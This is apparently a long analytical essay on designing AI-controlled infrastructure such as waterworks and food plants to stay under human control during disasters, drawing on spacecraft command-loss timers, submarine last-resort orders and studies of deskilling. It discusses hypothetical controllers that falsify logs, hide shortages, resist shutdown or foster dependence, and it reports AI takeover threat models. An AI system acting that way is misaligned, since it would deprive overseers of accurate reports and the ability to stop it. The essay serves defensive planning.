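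Remote supervisors need to know the plant's state, including pressures, flows and which machines are working. They should get some of these readings directly from sensors rather than through the controller. The plant also needs to send complete updates regularly. Bernard and colleagues had trouble because many of Remote Agent's messages made sense only if earlier ones had arrived. When messages were missing, one display made incorrect inferences about the plan. Another used numbered messages, so operators could at least see that some were missing.

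Supervisors also need the *plan*, with the expected time and result of each step. The Deep Space 1 team received a list of predicted events, partly so that the right specialists could be present. At a waterworks, the plan might be for the reserve pump to start at 14:00 and raise the pressure to 4 bar within five minutes. If the pressure doesn't rise, the supervisors know something is wrong even if the controller reports no fault.

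*Changes to software and equipment* matter because a series of small repairs can make a safe plant unsafe. Sliwa and colleagues recommend an audit trail that covers a system's original design, later changes, faults, maintenance and repairs. If a robot replaced a boiler sensor, the entry would include the old and new parts' serial numbers, a photograph and a test result. Supervisors could then see if the controller had replaced a safety sensor with one of its own.

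*Stocks* show how much time is left. Supervisors need a separate figure for each essential item, such as chlorine, seals and spare circuit boards, and an independent check on those figures. If the controller reports using 50 kg of chlorine a day but the tank's weight falls by 80 kg a day, there may be a leak, a faulty gauge or a false report.

Finally, people need *records that the controller can't alter*. One method is to give each log entry a checksum calculated from its contents and the previous entry's checksum. If the controller later changes an old entry, every checksum after it changes too, and people can detect this by comparing the log with a recent checksum stored elsewhere. This method can't detect an entry that was false when the controller wrote it. To check for false entries, people could compare the controller's log with one from a separate recorder that is connected directly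 to its own sensors and can add entries but not delete them.

### How many plants one person can supervise

More information also means more work. Suppose one operator supervises ten waterworks. Each raises six alarms a day that need a person, and each alarm takes ten minutes on average. Someone has to be on duty around the clock, so the share of time spent on alarms is:

(10 plants × 6 alarms × 10 minutes) / 1,440 minutes = 42%

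That looks comfortable, but alarms don't arrive at regular intervals. If they come at random and some take much longer than others, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of:

average wait = minutes per alarm × u / (1 − u)

Here *u* is the share of the operator's time spent on alarms. With 10 plants, the average wait is about 7 minutes. With 20, the operator is busy 83% of the time and the average wait rises to 50 minutes. With 24, alarms arrive as fast as the operator can handle them, and the queue keeps growing.

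Staffing one desk day and night takes about five people, allowing for leave, so a region with 100 plants would need ten desks and some 50 trained operators. If a pandemic kept half of the operators away, each remaining desk would have 20 plants and the 50-minute wait. Having the five remaining desks share a single queue would cut the average wait to about 7 minutes, but every operator would then have to understand all 100 plants.

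Sharing desks doesn't help much if one event affects every plant. If a storm set off three alarms at each of the 100 plants, the five desks would have 300 alarms to handle, and the last alarm would wait almost ten hours. The controllers would have to sort the alarms by urgency and handle the most urgent ones themselves, so they would make the most decisions on their own when people were least able to check them.

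Quiet periods cause a different problem, which is that supervisors may miss rare faults. Sliwa and colleagues observe that people are very poor at watching for them, while computers are good at it. Suppose the six daily alarms at each plant are requests to approve a repair, and one request in 1,000 contains a serious mistake. Across ten plants, a mistake would come up about every 17 days, and each of five people sharing the desk would see one about every 12 weeks. After hundreds of sound requests, a supervisor could easily approve the next one without reading it closely.

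If operators caught nine mistakes out of ten, a region with 100 plants would still approve a bad repair about every 17 days. Supervisors could measure the share operators actually catch by adding fake proposals with known mistakes, much as airports add images of weapons to X-ray screens. The software would have to keep any fake proposal that an operator approved from reaching the plant. The tests would also give operators some practice at spotting mistakes, but not at running a plant by hand.

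### AI systems as supervisors

AI systems could take over some of this checking because they don't get bored and can read every log entry. If one dealt with 80% of the alarms, an operator could supervise 50 plants with the same workload. An AI system could also check the repairs that operators approve. If it caught nine out of ten bad ones, and its misses were independent of the operators', the region would approve a bad repair about every 170 days instead of every 17. But if it missed the same mistakes as the operators, it would add almost nothing. It might also miss the same problems as the controller, particularly if both ran on the same model.

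Adding agents isn't necessarily safer. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but no program could do both.

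Claude Mythos Preview was the most capable model tested, and the share of sepsis cases caught by software its teams wrote was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by software its single agents wrote. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results on one task therefore did not reliably predict how its teams would behave on another.

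Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the logs and found that teams tested the finished sepsis software less often than single agents did, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they found it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The researchers call this *diffusion of responsibility*, meaning that each agent does its own part and leaves the safety of the whole to others. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task.

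Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, often helped. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The teams were all Claude models and were writing software rather than supervising machinery, so the size of the effect could be very different at a plant. Still, if one agent watches the pumps, another the chlorine and a third the stocks, all three could overlook a danger that involves the whole plant. Making one of them responsible for the whole plant's safety would be an easy precaution.

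The safety lead would need supervision too, and this may be difficult. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. People could test the safety lead with the same fake proposals they use to test human operators. Running it on separate hardware, with its own sensors and a model from a different developer, would be safer. The safety lead could be allowed to halt growth by itself, but people would still decide whether to cut off the water.

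## What the plant does when nobody answers

People can decide whether to cut off the water only while they can reach the plant. When they can't, the plant has to follow instructions they left beforehand. The two simplest are to stop or to continue, and both have a serious flaw. Stopping may shut down the waterworks in the disaster it was built for, and continuing means that cutting the link removes human oversight.

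The choice also affects how well the controller maintains its radio link. If its goal has drifted so that it tries to keep running above all else, it has a reason to keep the radio working when silence means stop, but to delay repairs when silence means continue. This is the reverse of the off-switch calculation, in which a controller that served people's interests was readier to consult them if silence let it proceed. But a plant that stops when it hears nothing is an easy target, because an attacker could cut off a region's water just by jamming a radio.

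### What silence can mean

All the plant can detect is that no valid command has arrived. At a waterworks, there are at least four possible explanations:

| What has happened | Do people need the water? | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| The link has broken | Yes | Keep supplying water and repair the link |
| Someone is jamming the link | Yes | Keep supplying water and reject unsigned orders |
| The operators are ill or dead, but other people have survived | Yes | Keep supplying water and look for someone else with authority |
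| Nobody has survived | No | Shut down safely |

The plant can narrow down the possible causes of the silence by testing its own equipment. If its receiver still picks up a public radio station, the fault is probably elsewhere. If the plant can contact the engineers using a second receiver on a different frequency, it can get the reason from them.

### Command-loss timers

Spacecraft designers have dealt with this problem for decades. Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, describes the command-loss timer on Cassini, a probe that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) operated at Saturn. It works as follows:

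1. A clock counts down, usually from several days. Each command from Earth resets it.
2. If the clock reaches zero, the software assumes that a fault is preventing the spacecraft from receiving commands.
3. The spacecraft switches off non-essential equipment, points its main antenna at the Sun, which from Saturn is close to the direction of Earth, and puts its radio into a known state. It then waits 15 hours for engineers to try to reach it.
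4. If no command arrives, it starts swapping radio units for their spares. After each set of changes, it waits five to seven hours.
5. If nothing works, it switches to its backup computer and starts the sequence again.
6. The first command to get through ends the search and resets the clock. The spacecraft keeps the settings that worked.

Most automatic fault responses on JPL spacecraft eventually disable themselves, so that a false alarm can't keep them running forever. The command-loss response instead repeats until a command arrives.

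A waterworks could copy the search for a working radio, but not the third step, safing. NASA's *Fault Protection* explains that safing ends the spacecraft's stored program and switches off everything not needed to protect its hardware and stay in contact. A probe can wait like that because nobody depends on its output from day to day. Morgan describes a closer parallel, in which a spacecraft must finish an event that can happen only once, such as a flyby, before it protects itself. A waterworks is always in that position because it must supply water continuously.

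Designers also have to choose the length of the countdown. A short one causes false alarms, while a long one delays the search for a working link. Matsumoto (2016) reports in *Voyager Interstellar Mission* that NASA's two Voyager probes had six-week timers, which their team tried to reset every week. If each weekly reset had an independent 10% chance of failing, six in a row would fail about once in a million times, but the failures would probably not be independent. Ludwig and Taylor point out in *Voyager Telecommunications* that only the station near Canberra can communicate with Voyager 2, so one long breakdown there could stop every reset.

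### How Voyager 2 regained contact

Morrison and Samz recount in *Voyage to Jupiter* that on 5 April 1978, during Voyager 2's first year of flight, a seven-day timer switched the spacecraft from its main receiver to its backup. The backup was faulty and couldn't follow the changes in signal frequency that the Earth's rotation causes, so engineers couldn't send commands to the spacecraft. After 12 hours without a command, the software switched back to the main receiver, which worked for about half an hour before it failed permanently.

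The engineers then had to wait another seven days for the timer to bring back the faulty backup, which would stay on for only 12 hours. They knew when this would happen and spent the week rehearsing. On 13 April, the station near Madrid sent a command, and nearly an hour later the team learned that the spacecraft had accepted it. A controller that improvised might have found a quicker solution, but the engineers wouldn't have known when to send the command. A plant should respond to silence just as predictably, and people outside should have a copy of the procedure.

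According to JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023), planned commands sent to Voyager 2 on 21 July 2023 accidentally turned its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. The spacecraft, 19.9 billion km away, could no longer receive commands or send back data. However, it is programmed to realign its antenna several times a year, and the next realignment was due on 15 October, 86 days after the mistake.

The team didn't wait that long. By 1 August, several antennas working together had picked up the spacecraft's carrier signal, which was too faint to contain readable data but showed that the spacecraft was still operating. The Canberra station then sent a command for the spacecraft to turn its antenna back towards Earth. Signals took 18.5 hours each way, so the team waited 37 hours for a result. Data began arriving again on 4 August. Three years later, Voyager 2 was still running three scientific instruments,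 according to JPL's *NASA Engineers Help Prolong Voyager 2’s Science Mission* (2026).

The October realignment was a good safeguard because it didn't require the software to notice a fault or find its cause. The response triggered by a command-loss timer is based on an assumed cause, which can be wrong. If Voyager 2's timer was still set to six weeks in 2023, it would have run out by about 1 September, and the software would have started swapping working radio parts. A plant could similarly restore its radio settings from a signed master copy on the first of every month, whether or not anything seemed wrong.

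The Voyager team has also moved away from having the spacecraft stop and wait, a rule that works less well the less often people can attend to a machine. After certain computer errors, the original software put the spacecraft into a quiet state until people intervened. Matsumoto explains that this became impractical as the distance grew and the team shrank. Engineers therefore wrote a change that restarts some critical functions automatically. Voyager 1 needed it in 2014, almost 20 years after they wrote it, and it worked.

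### When continuing is better than stopping

Let *q* be the probability that people still need the plant's output. *H* is the harm of stopping if they do, and *R* is the harm of continuing if they don't, for example through pollution or a runaway controller. Stopping causes an expected harm of *qH*, and continuing causes (1 − *q*)*R*, so the plant should continue if:

qH > (1 − q)R

If *q* is only 0.05 and *H* is 100, continuing is better as long as *R* is below about 5.3. So a plant that has almost certainly outlived its users should still keep running if this does little harm. In the pandemic case, where the engineers are ill but most residents are alive, *q* might be 0.95. With the same *H*, the waterworks should then continue unless *R* is above 1,900.

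Planners would have to apply the rule to each activity separately. Stopping work on a second pumping station might do only 1 unit of harm if people are still there, while continuing unsupervised might do 50 if nobody is left. With *q* at 0.95, the expected harm is 0.95 units from stopping and 2.5 from continuing. The robots should therefore stop building, even though people are probably still there, but the pumps should keep running.

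The rule leaves out the possibility that people still need water but the plant is harming them. If *D* is the expected harm from this, the condition becomes:

q(H − D) > (1 − q)R

In the first example, a *D* of 40 lowers the limit on *R* from 5.3 to about 3.2. If *D* is greater than *H*, perhaps because the water is poisonous, the plant should stop supplying it, whatever *q* is. A controller that has gone wrong is likely to underestimate *D*, so people should set these values in advance and have separate instruments test the water.

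The values also change over time. While the reservoir is full, stopping the pumps for a day does hardly any harm, but stopping them for a month could be disastrous. The harm of continuing may grow as the chlorine tanks corrode. No plant is known to use this rule, and nobody could estimate *q* precisely after a disaster. The rule mainly helps planners decide beforehand which activities should stop first.

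### Signs that people are still there

A plant can look for evidence of people nearby. Suppose the site leaves containers of water at its gate, and *q* starts at 0.05. If people need the water, there is an 80% chance that someone will collect a container in a given week. If nobody does, there is a 2% chance that an animal or a faulty sensor will make it look as if someone has. After a week with a collection:

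q = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.68

With *H* still at 100, continuing is now better unless *R* is above about 211. After a week without a collection, *q* falls to about 0.011 and the limit on *R* falls to 1.1.

Such evidence can mislead in both directions. A burst main looks like heavy demand on a flow meter, but night readings can help distinguish the two, because a leak runs steadily all night while people use much less water at 3 a.m. than at breakfast. Driverless lorries might collect containers for an automated warehouse whether or not anyone is alive. If that raised the chance of a collection with nobody alive from 2% to 50%, a collection would raise *q* only from 0.05 to 0.08. An automated power station and an automated waterworks could keep each other running, since one needs water and the other needs electricity, and each would go on recording a customer after everyone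 had died.

A lack of collections can be just as misleading, because people may be afraid of infection or unable to cross a damaged bridge. If the plant treated four quiet weeks as independent evidence, *q* would fall to about 0.009%. But if the same closed bridge explains all four, the last three weeks add almost no evidence and *q* should stay near 1.1%. People could also fake evidence, and a controller could report collections that never happened in order to keep running. The gate sensors should therefore report directly to the stop equipment.

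More simply, the plant could sound a siren once a week and display a notice telling people to press a button if they still need water. Anyone could press the button, because doing so would only show that somebody needs the water and would not let that person change the plant's orders.

### Between stopping and carrying on

With *expiring permissions*, the plant may do each activity only until a set date, unless someone with authority renews the permission. The most dangerous activities expire first, as do those that people would miss least. A schedule for the region's site, building on the graded stops described earlier, might look like this:

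| Time since last renewal | What the plant may no longer do |
|---|---|
| 1 day | Change its control software |
| 1 week | Build new equipment |
| 2 months | Make anything except water, power and spare parts |
| 1 year | Use the AI controller; a fixed program takes over |
| 5 years | Supply water, unless people at the site ask it to continue |

This is a proposal, but computing already relies on permissions that expire. Some websites become unreachable because their owners forget to renew their security certificates. A plant's permissions could lapse the same way, with worse consequences. The schedule could also block a vital software repair in the second week of a disaster. It would need a clock that the controller couldn't set back, preferably inside the stop equipment.

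The closest precedent in spaceflight is a shutdown schedule that Matsumoto describes as planned for both Voyagers. If commands stopped for good, each instrument and heater would switch off on its own date as the power supply weakened. The schedule was meant to save electricity, not to limit what the spacecraft could do.

Designers could instead *freeze the design* as soon as contact ends. The plant would keep replacing worn parts with identical ones, but it would neither grow nor change its software. Compliance is easy to check afterwards, and the freeze prevents the controller from gradually rewriting itself. But it also leaves every existing software fault in place, and the plant can't switch to a different part when the original runs out.

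Another option is *production at a fixed level*, such as 40 million litres a day. Survivors would know what to expect, but the plant would waste chlorine if half of them left and fall short if refugees arrived. Voyager comes close to this approach, with a basic program that repeats every year without new orders. The team has also given both spacecraft a reduced mission to follow if they can no longer receive commands. Morrison and Samz describe an early version for Voyager 2, in which the platform carrying its cameras would move between three positions instead of thousands. Neither spacecraft had needed its reduced mission by 2016, so neither mission had been tested over years of operation without commands.

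A *final shutdown date*, like the termination dates suggested for self-copying machines, limits how long a faulty plant can do harm, but it may arrive before the disaster ends. Voyager's stored directions for pointing its antenna originally ran until 2017 for Voyager 2 and 2020 for Voyager 1. In 2009 engineers extended both to 2030, which they could do because they were still in contact with the spacecraft. At an isolated plant, people on site could be allowed to postpone the shutdown by 90 days at a time, and it would go ahead if nobody came.

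These designs work better together. The plant could freeze its design first, then let other permissions expire while it adjusted its water supply to demand within fixed limits. Nobody has tried such a combination.

### Who has authority after a collapse

All of these arrangements require the plant to recognise who may renew its permissions. In a short emergency, those are the people who hold the signing keys. After a collapse, most of them may be dead, and the ministry that appointed them may no longer exist.

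Suppose the plant requires two keys, and each keyholder independently has a 20% chance of still being reachable. Five keyholders then have a 26% chance of being able to renew the permissions, while 20 have a 93% chance. But with the same 1% risk of theft per key as before, increasing the number of keyholders from five to 20 raises an attacker's chance of holding two keys from 0.1% to 1.7%.

Having a key doesn't prove that someone has the right to run the plant. A dead official's key still works if someone else finds it, and a later government with the right to run the plant may have no keys. Planners could write an order of succession into the plant's instructions, perhaps starting with the water authority, then the regional hospital, then a neighbouring region. Each successor would have its own keys, which would start to work only after a set period without contact from those before it.

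Survivors outside this order would need another way to prove their authority. Planners could store sealed keys in public buildings, such as the fire station, the hospital and several schools, and the plant could accept a claim from anyone who brought most of them. It would announce the claim by radio and at its gate, then wait 30 days for an existing keyholder to object. This would show that the claimants could move around the region and that no known authority had opposed them, but not that other residents had chosen them. A gang could collect the keys as easily as a council could, and its digital signatures would be just as valid.

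It would therefore be safer to limit what survivors can do with such a claim. They could ask for more water, postpone the final shutdown or halt construction, but not restart growth, change the plant's goals or cut off a district. These limits might frustrate a legitimate new government, which would have to send engineers to take over the plant by hand, but they would also make the plant less useful to a gang.

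### Orders for after a government has gone

Britain's nuclear-armed submarines carry orders for this situation. Each prime minister writes identical letters to the four commanders, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse* reports that each letter is kept unread in a safe inside another safe. TWZ's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* states that the letters are destroyed unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

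Before opening the letter, the crew makes a series of checks. The historian Peter Hennessy says one of the last is whether the BBC's *Today* radio programme has been silent for several days (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2007). The options reportedly include retaliating, sailing to Australia, joining American command if it still exists, and leaving the decision to the commander. tompashby, in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, traces this list to a 2016 newspaper report. The Ministry of Defence said in July 2026 that it held no information on the options.

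There is little public evidence. *United Kingdom*, a paper on British nuclear command and control, says that the government classified every part of the current arrangements until it helped with a BBC programme in December 2008. Hennessy's account predates the programme and relies partly on an unnamed planner. No commander has had to act on a letter after the loss of the government, so we can learn from the system how such orders are designed, but not how well they work.

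Parts of this design would suit a plant. The checks rely on more than the military's own radio link, and a waterworks could likewise listen for several broadcasters before concluding that the authorities were gone. New orders replace the old ones whenever the prime minister changes, so the letters don't outlast the authority of the person who wrote them. Under two of the reported options, the submarine goes to a surviving ally, and a plant's instructions could similarly name a neighbouring region.

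Secrecy may help to deter an enemy, but a plant's orders should be public and posted at the gate, because survivors need to know when their water will stop and how to prevent it. The Ministry of Defence says that it doesn't keep old letters, which prevents later governments from learning from them. A plant should keep every past version of its orders.

Leaving the decision to the commander is the submarine option least suited to an automated plant. A submarine commander is a trained officer who answers to the law and has a crew that can object. The same order would give an automated waterworks controller the widest discretion when nobody could correct its mistakes. If planners can't decide what the controller should do, a narrow default would be safer, such as to supply water, build nothing and leave its software unchanged until someone arrives.

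## Dependence between people and the plant

Suppose engineers reach the waterworks after a year. They suspect that the controller's goal has drifted and want to stop the plant for an inspection. They have the keys and a working switch, but the region has no other clean water, and the people who once ran the pumps by hand have died, moved away or forgotten how. The region therefore can't go without the plant for as long as the inspection would take.

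### When a working switch becomes unusable

NASA's 1980 team recognised this problem, writing that a civilisation gets used to its machines and large organisations all too easily. They asked, "Could we unplug all our computers today?" and then asked the same about the Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions. They thought that undoing the industrial revolution would kill hundreds of millions of people. They didn't estimate how dependent people might become on a lunar factory.

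In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that an organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it very hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative to the system. They ask whether people can still take a job back in practice, rather than whether they have the right to.

Gruetzemacher calls the gradual version of this "slow capture". Over years, people come to rely on AI systems in one critical sector after another, while their own skills and means of oversight decline. He classes it as accidental loss of control, because no system is working against anyone. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-outs that people can reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. For adversarial systems, he recommends escalation, in which people authorise each step and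 keep it in place until they have verified that the danger is over.

Circuit breakers seem a poor fit for slow capture, because no sudden event trips them. A region could instead limit dependence directly, for example by halting further automation if people can no longer supply 40% of its needs without the plant.

Gruetzemacher also argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know that its harm will be manageable. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *p* be the probability that the controller is dangerous, *L* the number of deaths that stopping it would then prevent, and *C* the number of deaths the shutdown itself would cause. Stopping saves lives on average if:

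pL > C

If *L* is 50,000 and a shutdown without reserves would kill 10,000 people, leaders should order one only if they are more than 20% sure the controller is dangerous. If reserves cut the deaths from a shutdown to 100, that threshold falls to 0.2%. Early signs of trouble are usually weak evidence, so a region without reserves would have to ignore most of them.

Gruetzemacher adds that reserves might deter an AI system from trying to seize control, because people who can survive a shutdown can credibly threaten one. This is an argument rather than a finding, and it applies only to a system that plans ahead and takes the threat into account.

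A controller could also increase people's dependence without resisting shutdown. If its job is to keep costs down, it has an ordinary reason to run down stocks and postpone maintenance on the manual pumps. A controller that also aimed to avoid being shut down would have a further reason to do both. People should therefore set the minimum stocks themselves and keep the manual equipment under their own control.

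Depending on an automated plant is dangerous even if nobody ever wants to shut it off. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models an economy run entirely by AI that outperforms people at every valuable task. In one scenario, the AI stops working, perhaps because it has altered itself to feel fully rewarded for doing nothing. By then, robot-run factories that no person can operate or maintain have replaced the machines that people understood. People have to rebuild with their own labour and might fall back to a primitive level of technology amid violent conflict. Growiec and Prettner don't calculate how likely this is, and they say that whether it threatens humanity's survival depends on the state of the world when the AI stops. A region with one automated waterworks would face a smaller version of the same problem.

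### Losing the skill to take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest task, watching for the unexpected, while eroding the skill they need for it (as summarised in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, 2026). *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that more reliable automation makes human takeovers rarer and more demanding, so people are less practised when they have to take over.

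Suppose five operators share a waterworks, and one of them has to take over from the controller once a month. Each operator then takes over more than twice a year. If a better controller requires a takeover only once in five years, each operator will take over about once in 25 years, probably for a fault that the controller could not handle.

*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a vicious cycle in which people who lose track of what a process is doing are less likely to take over, and so lose still more skill. Aviation has dealt with this problem the longest. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research concluding that cockpit automation erodes airline pilots' fine-motor flying skills.

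Measurements involving AI are newer and weaker. The best known comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that after hospitals introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. But the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per procedure also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

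*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a puzzle experiment in which people who had asked an AI system for help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, 11% fewer than the 3.86 solved by people who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so the gap may exist because weaker solvers asked more often.

Other evidence concerns skills that people never acquire. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. They were also not significantly faster. A plant that runs itself for 20 years would have the same problem, because its younger operators would never have learned to run it manually.

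*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls the evidence for skill loss "nascent" and proposes a stricter measure, which compares how well people decide after losing the assistance with how well they would have decided if they had never had it. A waterworks could estimate this difference by randomly assigning some crews to regular manual work and then testing every crew without the controller. None of the AI studies above involved industrial operators, so nobody knows how much of a region's manual capacity would survive ten years of automation, and planners shouldn't assume that all of it would.

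Practice is the obvious remedy. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, notes that skill loss is in principle the easiest such harm to reverse, because people can resume the work they had handed over. The controller's design might also help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites experiments in which assistants that guided people instead of giving them the answer prevented a loss of performance, though the people they guided did no better than those who had no AI. When a pump failed and there was time, the controller could ask the operators for their diagnosis before displaying its own.

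### How long people can manage without the plant

Suppose an automated plant makes all of a region's food. Let *S* be the number of days that the region's stocks would last on their own, and *m* the share of its needs that people can produce without the plant. The stocks then have to cover only the rest, so people can manage for:

T = S / (1 − m)

With 30 days of stock and manual production covering 40% of need, people can manage for 50 days. If inspecting the plant takes 70 days, they need either manual production covering about 57% of need or 42 days of stock. Rationing also extends the time available. If people cut their consumption by a fifth, the stock has to cover 40% of normal need instead of 60%, and 30 days of stock lasts 75 days.

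These figures assume that manual production starts at once. If the crews need ten days to start, the 50 days fall to about 43. The result is about the same if the crews are out of practice and manual production reaches only 30% instead of 40%. The region also has to last through the restart of the plant, not only the inspection.

Running out of stocks early could undo the whole effort. Gruetzemacher warns that people who lift containment before dealing with the threat are back where they started. If engineers had to restart the plant on day 50 of a 70-day inspection, they would return control to a system they had not finished checking, having used up the stocks they would need for a second attempt.

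Water is harder to store but easier to ration, so a modest manual plant is more useful than a much bigger reservoir. The site described earlier holds only two days' supply at normal use, which manual production at 40% of normal output would stretch to just over three. But if people can live on 10 million litres a day instead of 40 million, manual production at 25% would meet the whole ration, and they could keep the automated plant off for as long as the crews and their supplies held out.

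Richards provides real figures for food. He estimates how long countries could live on their stocks if all agriculture stopped, assuming rations of 2,100 kilocalories a day and much less waste. At the yearly low in September, the United States has enough for 21 to 22 months, and in December, after the main harvests, for almost 70. To compare countries, he uses data that count each crop just before its harvest, which understate the total:

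| Country | Months of stored food |
|---|---|
| Indonesia | 21 |
| China | 20 |
| United States | 18 |
| Russia | 9 |
| Mexico | 7 |
| Brazil | 6 |
| India, Pakistan, Bangladesh | 4 each |
| Nigeria | 3 |

Even three months of food stocks would be enough for a 70-day inspection, but they would not be available for that after a disaster that ended agriculture. Richards estimates that a factory making food from microbes would take between 22 and 50 months to build and start up, depending on how far people could speed up the work and whether they had built one before. If the disaster struck in September, the factories would begin feeding the country only as the stocks ran out, even on the fastest schedule, and a slower one would leave a gap. If an automated controller ran those factories, people would be completely dependent on it from the first day, with no food reserve to cover a shutdown.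 The factories would need spare capacity to build up a new reserve. If they produced 10% more food than people needed, they would take 300 days to add 30 days of food.

His figures also show why planners can't measure a fallback by volume alone. By converting existing ethanol plants, paper mills and breweries, the United States could make enough sugar from wood to supply about 52% of its calories, though this would take more than twice as much of a key enzyme as the country now makes. But if the rest of the diet were microbial food, people would get too little fat once sugar exceeded about a third of their calories. A 30-day food stock would last 62 days if the fallback supplied 52% of calories, but only 45 days if it supplied a third.

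Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start preparing for shutdowns, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. He says no state has acted on their work.

### Unlike plants, drills and cold starts

A region with several plants could inspect one while the others kept running. If three plants can each supply half of the region's needs, people can stop any one of them without a shortage. This requires 50% more capacity than the region normally uses.

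Spare capacity across three plants helps only if the plants don't share the same fault. If all three run the same AI model and engineers find that it has drifted at one plant, they have reason to stop all three, and the spare capacity is useless. The plants should therefore differ in their controllers and, where possible, in their technology. One might run on a fixed program and another might depend mostly on gravity and manual valves. Different plants are harder to keep running for a long time, though, because they share fewer spare parts and their operators must learn several systems.

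Shutdown drills show whether a fallback exists in practice. Suppose people switch off the food plant for one day a month and produce 40% of the region's food needs by hand. Each drill uses 0.6 days of stock, or 7.2 days a year, so the plant must produce about 2% more to make up for it. The drills give crews regular practice and help planners learn whether the true figure is 40% or 15%. A one-day drill won't show whether a crew can keep working for seven weeks, so planners should also run occasional longer drills, preferably when stocks are high.

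Drills carry risks. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster began during a test of how the reactor would cope with a loss of power. People should start with one part of the plant and have a way to end the drill early. As with inspections, they should vary the dates so that a controller can't stockpile supplies beforehand to hide a shortfall.

The riskiest part may be restarting from cold. A steam power station needs electricity for its pumps and fans before it can generate any. At the region's site, the power station also needs water from the waterworks, which needs electricity from the power station. Either can restart easily while the other is running, but if both stop, people need a diesel generator and a tank of clean water to restart them. Robots with flat batteries can't help until the power is back, so people must be able to do the first steps by hand, using paper instructions. If nobody has ever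 restarted the plant from cold, leaders have good reason to fear that a shutdown would be permanent.

Gruetzemacher recommends that people also control the restart. Two people would have to authorise it in person, and systems would come back in a limited "safe mode" for checks. At the waterworks, a fixed program could run the pumps during those checks while the AI controller and robots stayed off.

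### The dependence that protects people

AI systems also depend on people, who build their chips, repair the power stations and mine the raw materials. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argued in January 2026 that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before they could kill everyone without "taking themselves down with us". If she is right, their need for human labour is a safeguard, and industry that runs without people would remove it. A resilience plan that builds such industry to protect people from a pandemic could therefore also make it possible for AI to survive without them.

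Cotra herself thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in control while still relying on people for important physical work. They might also manipulate or coerce some people into building the industry they lacked, perhaps in secret. So the safeguard protects mainly against extinction and much less against a takeover that leaves people alive as workers. It also assumes that the AI system cares what happens after everyone is dead and doesn't overestimate its self-sufficiency, since a system that did could still kill everyone and fail afterwards.

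People might not notice when the safeguard disappeared. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people do a few remaining tasks, and nobody can tell how replaceable those people are. She also expects companies to automate the whole chain of chip production for profit as soon as they can. If they do, giving up resilience plants would preserve the safeguard only briefly, if at all.

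How much a plant weakens the safeguard depends on what it can make. A waterworks that runs for a year on stored parts can't produce chips or build another power station, so it would do very little to keep AI systems running after people had died. A lunar factory that could copy itself and make its own electronics would do far more. Most resilience plans on Earth need only plants like the waterworks.

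The more ambitious systems also have large possible benefits. If there is a 1% chance of a disaster in which self-sufficient industry would save 100 million lives, building it would save a million lives on average. With 8 billion people alive, the expected deaths would equal the expected lives saved if building it raised the chance of extinction by one in 8,000. For a waterworks that would save 300,000 people in the same disaster, the limit is one in 2.7 million. Counting future generations would make both limits much stricter. These inputs are invented, and nobody can estimate changes in extinction risk that precisely. But the comparison suggests that the safeguard argument is a serious reason to hesitate over a factory with complete closure, especially if stored parts would meet the same need, and a weak reason to refuse a waterworks.

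### Parts and tasks kept in human hands

Designers could keep the safeguard by making sure a plant always needs something only people can provide. Gruetzemacher suggests that autonomous robots should stop working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorisation from infrastructure that people control. The robots' hardware would enforce this, so software could not override it. He also wants people to keep a physical means of shutting down all large power plants. An authorisation is easy to send, but a controller that can rebuild its robots might be able to leave out the hardware that checks for it. A physical part that the plant can't make is harder to do without. Computer chips are the natural choice, because a plant is unlikely to be able to make them anyway.

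If people withhold an essential part, the plant can keep running until its stock of that part runs out. A stock large enough to last through a long disaster therefore gives people only slow control. Suppose periods of isolation last 60 days on average, with many short ones and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution). A site with 30 days' worth of the part will run out in 61% of these periods. With 90 days' worth it will run out in 22%, and with a year's worth in 0.2%. But a year's worth also lets a controller that has gone wrong keep running for a year after people stop supplying the part.

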